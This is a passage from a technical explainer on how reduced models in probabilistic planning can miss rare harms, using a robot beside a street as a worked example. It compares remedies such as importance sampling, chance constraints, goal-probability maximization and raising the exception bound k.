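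The 60% comes from making each state's share proportional to its true probability times √(mean² + variance), where the mean and variance describe the total reward the agent collects from that state. The product is 0.99 × 5.13 = 5.1 for the common state and 0.01 × 756 = 7.6 for the rare state, which gives shares of 40% and 60%. This is close to ranking outcomes by probability times severity, but the product is used only to decide which states to examine. The weights restore the true probability when the planner compares actions. A determinization that keeps a harmful outcome has no such correction, so it treats a 1% harm as certain.

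In a simulated minefield where stepping on a mine carries a penalty of 1,000, IS-DESPOT with 500 scenarios raised the average reward from −11.1 to −3.5 and set off fewer mines. On a rock-collecting task without rare harms, it did about as well as plain DESPOT. Luo and colleagues say the method helps only when a task contains significant but unlikely events.

They learned the sampling shares from 50,000 offline simulations per task, grouping states by a few features such as the distance to the nearest mine. These simulations used plain DESPOT, so the method can emphasize a harm only if it occurred in them. An event with probability 0.01 appears about 500 times in 50,000 runs, but a one-in-a-million event has a 95% chance of never appearing. Their error bound also grows with the largest weight, for the same reason that long trips are a problem for the tester.

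Rare harmful events can be sampled more often than they occur, with weights to correct for the difference. *LEADER* (2022) applies this method to driving and learns which critical events to emphasize because they lead to hazards. *FIRE* (2022) oversamples server failures while training a learner to decide where a network operator should run services and keep backups.

### When the full model accepts the harm

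An agent may still risk a harm that its model includes. Suppose recovery from the street costs 100 instead of 1,000. RETURN then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, FAST costs 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1, and SLOW costs 3 + 0.02 × 11 = 3.22. An agent planning with the full model, which includes every outcome at its true probability, therefore chooses FAST and accepts a 0.01 chance of a fall. This is the right decision if 100 accounts for all the harm of a fall. If it covers only the time needed to get back onto the sidewalk, and not the danger to the robot or to drivers, the plan is reckless, and changing which outcomes the model includes won't correct it.

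One remedy is to limit the chance of harm directly. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose chance of a fall is at most, say, 0.005. FAST exceeds this limit, so the planner chooses SLOW, which has a 0.002 chance of a fall and an expected cost 1.12 higher per trip.

The Bellman equation can't enforce such a limit by itself, because the allowance covers the whole trip and the risk acceptable in one state depends on the risk the agent runs elsewhere. The standard approach is a linear program, a minimization in which every quantity enters only in proportion to its size. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. For the robot, let F, L and R be these numbers for FAST, SLOW and RETURN:

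- minimize F + 3L + 11R;
- subject to F + L = 1, because the robot leaves the start once;
- R = 0.1F + 0.02L, because only a slip leads to the edge;
- 0.1R ≤ 0.005, which is the limit on falls.

The solution is F = 0.375. If the planner may choose at random, the robot goes FAST on 37.5% of trips, at an average cost of 2.80, and falls on exactly 0.5% of trips overall. A user who wants every trip to stay within the limit has to rule out random choices, which leaves only SLOW. With a limit of 0.001, no policy meets the limit.

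The limit works only if the model includes the harmful outcome. With k = 1, the model gives a fall zero probability at both speeds, so FAST satisfies any limit.

### Putting the goal ahead of cost

For harms that end the trip, Kolobov and colleagues offer a choice between two objectives. One uses a finite penalty, which caps costs and suits losses that have a price. In their example, a fan remembers a concert in another city only on the day it takes place. A business jet would almost certainly get the fan there in time. A regular flight with a layover costs much less, but the fan may miss the connection. The regular flight is the rational choice because missing the concert costs no more than the ticket.

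An ascent of Mount Everest is different if the climbers regard death as infinitely costly. Every route carries some risk of death, so every expected cost is infinite and comparing costs is useless. Kolobov and colleagues therefore maximize the probability of reaching the goal first and compare costs only among policies that tie. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s.
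2. Discard every action that falls short of this probability, and every dead end.
3. Replace each remaining transition probability T(s, a, s′) with T(s, a, s′) · P\*(s′) / P\*(s), the probability of that step given that the agent does reach the goal.
4. Solve the resulting problem as an ordinary SSP.

If the street is a dead end, FAST reaches the goal with probability 0.99 and SLOW with 0.998, so the second step discards FAST. The third step deletes the fall, because a successful trip never includes one, and SLOW then has an expected cost of about 3.02. Deleting the fall resembles the rescaling that led the reduced models to reckless plans, but it does no harm here because the planner has already used the probability of a fall to choose the speed.

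Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies. For the robot, the threshold is 240. Solving with a finite penalty was at least ten times faster on their 21 benchmark problems, and raising the penalty from 500 to 500 million changed the solving time by at most a factor of 1.5. That depended on heuristics that recognized most dead ends immediately. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) reports solving such problems up to ten times faster.

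Ranking success strictly ahead of cost also has drawbacks. The robot would go SLOW even at a cost of 3,000 a trip, to raise its chance of success by 0.8 percentage points. If it can recover from the street, it is certain to reach the goal at either speed, so it chooses by cost again, and with a recovery cost of 100 it goes FAST. A limit on the chance of harm handles both cases better because it sets how much risk is acceptable and applies to harms the agent can recover from.

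### Comparing the repairs

If the test shows that a reduced model leads to too much harm, the modeler can respond in several ways. The table compares them for the robot beside the street, with recovery at 1,000 in every row but the last.

| Repair | Effect on the robot | Main cost | Must someone know the harm beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep marked harms as primary outcomes | Keeping the fall as a second primary outcome of RETURN lowers the k it needs from 2 to 1 | More outcome sequences wherever the action occurs | Yes |
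| Raise k | SLOW from k = 2 | Longer planning, and harmless exceptions use up the allowance | No |
| Lower the selection threshold | SLOW at 0.01 or 0.002, depending on how the selector estimates reachability | Full detail in many more states | Yes |
| Rank by probability times severity | A cutoff of 1 gives SLOW beside the street and FAST beside a lawn | A severity for each harm and good estimates of small probabilities | Yes |
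| Limit the chance of harm | SLOW even if recovery costs only 100 | A larger optimization problem, in a model that contains the harm | Yes |

When a harmful outcome is kept as primary, the safe outcome has to stay primary too, or rescaling will make the harm certain. Marking only the fall as primary doesn't help at k = 0, because the model still leaves out the slip that leads to it. At k = 1 the slip uses the one exception, and the model then contains both outcomes of RETURN at their true probabilities, so FAST gets its correct cost of 11.1. Keeping both outcomes adds little computation if the action is rare, but a lot if the robot takes it at every step.

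Of the repairs in the table, only raising k can add a harm that nobody listed. A model with k = 2 includes every outcome reachable from the start with at most two exceptions, and the planner takes a harmful outcome among them into account as long as the full model assigns it a cost. On the racetrack, though, going from k = 1 to k = 2 multiplied planning time by about 8 to 19, depending on the goal and the number of primary outcomes. Without a list of harms, the modeler also can't tell when k is large enough.

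The 0.25 threshold and the product ranking both use estimated probabilities, so sampling error affects both. If 30 plain runs at high speed produce no fall, the estimated probability of a fall is zero, and so is its product with severity, however severe the fall would be. A modeler who ranks by the product should estimate the probabilities with importance sampling or compute them exactly.

None of these repairs can add an outcome that the full model lacks. If the robot's wheel can lock and tip it into the street, but nobody put this into the model, then raising k doesn't add it, the simulator never produces it, and every plan satisfies any limit on its probability. The test can expose such a gap only if the harm is on the list. If the search in the second step finds no route to a listed harm, however many exceptions it allows, then either the harm is impossible or the full model is incomplete.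 A harm missing from both the list and the model will show up only in real operation. By the same arithmetic, 299 trips without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1%.
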